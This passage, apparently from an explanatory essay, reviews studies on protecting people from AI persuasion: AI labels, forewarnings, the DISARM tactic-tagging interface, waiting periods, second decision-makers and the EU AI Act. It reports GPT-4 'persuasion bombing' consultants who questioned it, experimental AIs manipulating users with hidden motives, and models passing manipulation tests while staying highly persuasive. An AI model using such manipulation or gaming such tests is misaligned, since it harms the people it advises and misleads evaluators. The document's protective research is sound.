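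These experiments support the explanation better than a correlation would, because they changed people's reasons for arguing. However, few people care deeply about when to exercise, whereas people with a conspiracy theory to defend may argue with anyone. That could explain why AI reduced such beliefs whether or not participants recognised it as an AI, a result reported in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

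In Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, 482 Americans considered personal dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then read an AI's response to their choice. Disagreement from the AI did not significantly reduce their confidence. This conflicts less with Tomaino's results than it seems, because the study did not compare the AI with a person and measured confidence after a single response.

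Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a different explanation from Zakary Tormala and a colleague. They found that people were more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI, which participants saw as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. This could give AI an advantage even without a conversation, contrary to Tomaino's result for one-way messages.

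Arguing back also has limits as a defence. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 business consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a company's clothing brands to invest in. When the consultants questioned its suggestions, GPT-4 often responded with more persuasion, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". And arguing back strengthens whatever opinion a person already holds, so it can protect a bad decision as well as a good one.

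### Labels and warnings

The simplest protection is to label AI-written messages, so that readers who distrust AI could give them less weight. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

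Support rose by an average of 9.74 points across the whole experiment. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, interval −1.73 to 1.96), even though 94.6% of the people who saw it believed it. The word "expert" may have made the AI sound more credible, so a plainer label could have a different effect. The result also comes from 2024, when people knew less about what AI could do.

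An AI label identifies the speaker, but a forewarning also describes what the speaker may be trying to do, which prompts the check on a speaker's interests that Mercier describes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a forewarning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an AI about politics, some participants read that language models can sound confident while giving a biased selection of facts, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate.

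The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). It did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Telling participants which side the AI would take had no detectable additional effect, so it seems to be enough for people to know that the AI might take a side.

The warning's benefit may have been smaller than "half" suggests. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points, the warning reduced the shift by 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42-point average without it. The half and quarter figures weight the topics differently, and the average shift is very uncertain (0.50 to 16.34). Participants read the warning immediately before the conversation, and a warning read months earlier might have much less effect. The experiments could not show whether the warning makes people reject good arguments along with bad ones.

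The label study used single messages and the warning study used conversations, so the better result for warnings does not prove that disclosing motives works better than disclosing authorship. An experiment that randomly assigned labels and warnings to the same conversations could show which works better.

Inoculation prepares people for a specific misleading argument by showing them a weak version of it with a reply, so that they have an answer ready when they meet the full version. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation and forewarning increased resistance by about d = 0.35 to 0.43. If scores follow a normal distribution, a typical person with this preparation would be more resistant than about 64–67% of people without it. Inoculation is harder to use against a speaker who can think of unexpected arguments.

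### Showing tactics during the conversation

In Smith and colleagues' October 2026 experiment, an interface called DISARM produced the labels that exposed an AI's tactics and hidden motives. It works in three steps.

1. After the AI's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot may be manipulative. Tags then mark replies that apply emotional, cognitive or social pressure.
2. If the user opens a tagged reply, the interface highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic and explains which hidden motive it may serve.
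3. A summary counts the tactics and motives across the whole conversation.

The interface cut the average shift towards the AI's goal from 15.3 points to 3.3, but it relied on a plan in which the AI recorded its tactic before each reply. Real users would not have access to that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two people's labels agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

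People also did not always resist manipulation when they recognised it. Participants who saw the tags went along with the AI in about 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along more often moved further towards the AI's goal (r = 0.28), though people who already agreed had less reason to object. The tags lowered people's opinion of the AI's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice.

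### Changing how the decision is made

Labels and warnings are meant to make the listener more resistant. Other protections are designed so that, even if a speaker succeeds, one conversation is not enough to change the decision. The contests between AI and human persuaders did not test this second kind of protection, so the case for it depends on indirect evidence.

**Waiting periods** protect against scarcity, fatigue and other cues whose influence fades. In the earlier example, an AI raised the share of people who act at once from 31% to 56%. If people had to wait a month and 40% of the AI's effect remained, only about 40% of them would act.

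Many countries give people who buy from doorstep sellers a right to cancel. This protects them less than a compulsory wait, because the customer has to notice the mistake and act on it, and the money has to be recoverable. Neither measure does much against a romance fraudster who keeps talking to the victim for months. The daughter may not have time to wait, although she could still sleep for a few hours before signing if her mother is stable.

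Limits on the length of a conversation work in a similar way. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* cites an analysis of proven false confessions in which 84% of the interrogations had lasted more than six hours. Even supporters of confrontational questioning recommend stopping after four hours.

**A second decision-maker** protects against misplaced trust, because the speaker also has to persuade someone who may not share that trust. In the 2026 contest, AI persuaded 48% of initial opponents. If two such people had to agree and each decided independently, the chance of persuading both would be 0.48², or 23%. The protection is much weaker if they rely on the same source, as the politician and her colleagues did in the example of the AI adviser. Requiring two people to agree also means that more good proposals are rejected. If each person would independently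 approve a good proposal 90% of the time, both would approve it only 81% of the time.

**Independent advice** can help when a speaker leaves out the fact that matters, which is the problem the information view raises. But having people to ask may not be enough. DeLiema and colleagues expected older people who consulted trusted friends or relatives about money to suffer fewer frauds. They found no such benefit, and one version of the analysis linked frequent advice to 14% more frauds. People may have started asking for help after they lost money. Victims may also have hidden the offer from their advisers, often on the fraudster's instructions, or first heard about it from a trusted friend.

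The survey therefore suggests that independent advice protects a decision only if the adviser is consulted about that decision, not that such advice is useless. This is a reason for a bank or hospital to arrange the consultation rather than leave it to the person under pressure.

**Criteria fixed in advance** mainly protect a decision from the influence of wording. The mother could have written down, while she was well, the conditions under which she would refuse resuscitation. The doctor's wording would then matter less, because the daughter would be asking whether those conditions applied. A client could decide before meeting an adviser to reject any pension fund above a certain fee.

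Criteria can also require the same information every time. A hospital form that always stated both the likely benefit and the likely suffering could weaken the effect of wording, as complete descriptions did in DeKay's experiment. A high standard of proof also helps, because a speaker who chooses the evidence, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, then has little to gain. No criterion helps much if the speaker can invent the facts that satisfy it, so someone else has to check those facts.

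### Law and company policy

The European Union's AI Act includes labelling rules meant to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but Gallegos and colleagues' evidence suggests that this is unlikely to make the content less persuasive. Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

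Akbulut and colleagues point out that these bans apply only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm". An AI that manipulated someone out of their savings could therefore break the law, while one that used the same tactics to sell them a slightly worse fitness tracker probably would not. The harm requirement keeps the bans from covering ordinary advertising, but small harms to millions of people could add up to a large one. The requirement also makes it hard to test before release whether a system would violate the bans, because researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm in an experiment.

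AI companies have taken different approaches to manipulation and persuasion. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. The manipulation results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro came from the methods in Akbulut and colleagues' study. By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to its usage rules and guidelines for model behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues note that Anthropic and Meta have also referred to manipulation or related behaviour in documents published with their models.

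A company can forbid its model to use guilt or false urgency and count how often the model uses them anyway. But in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the frequency of such tactics was a poor predictor of persuasion, so a model could pass a test for manipulative behaviour and still be very persuasive.
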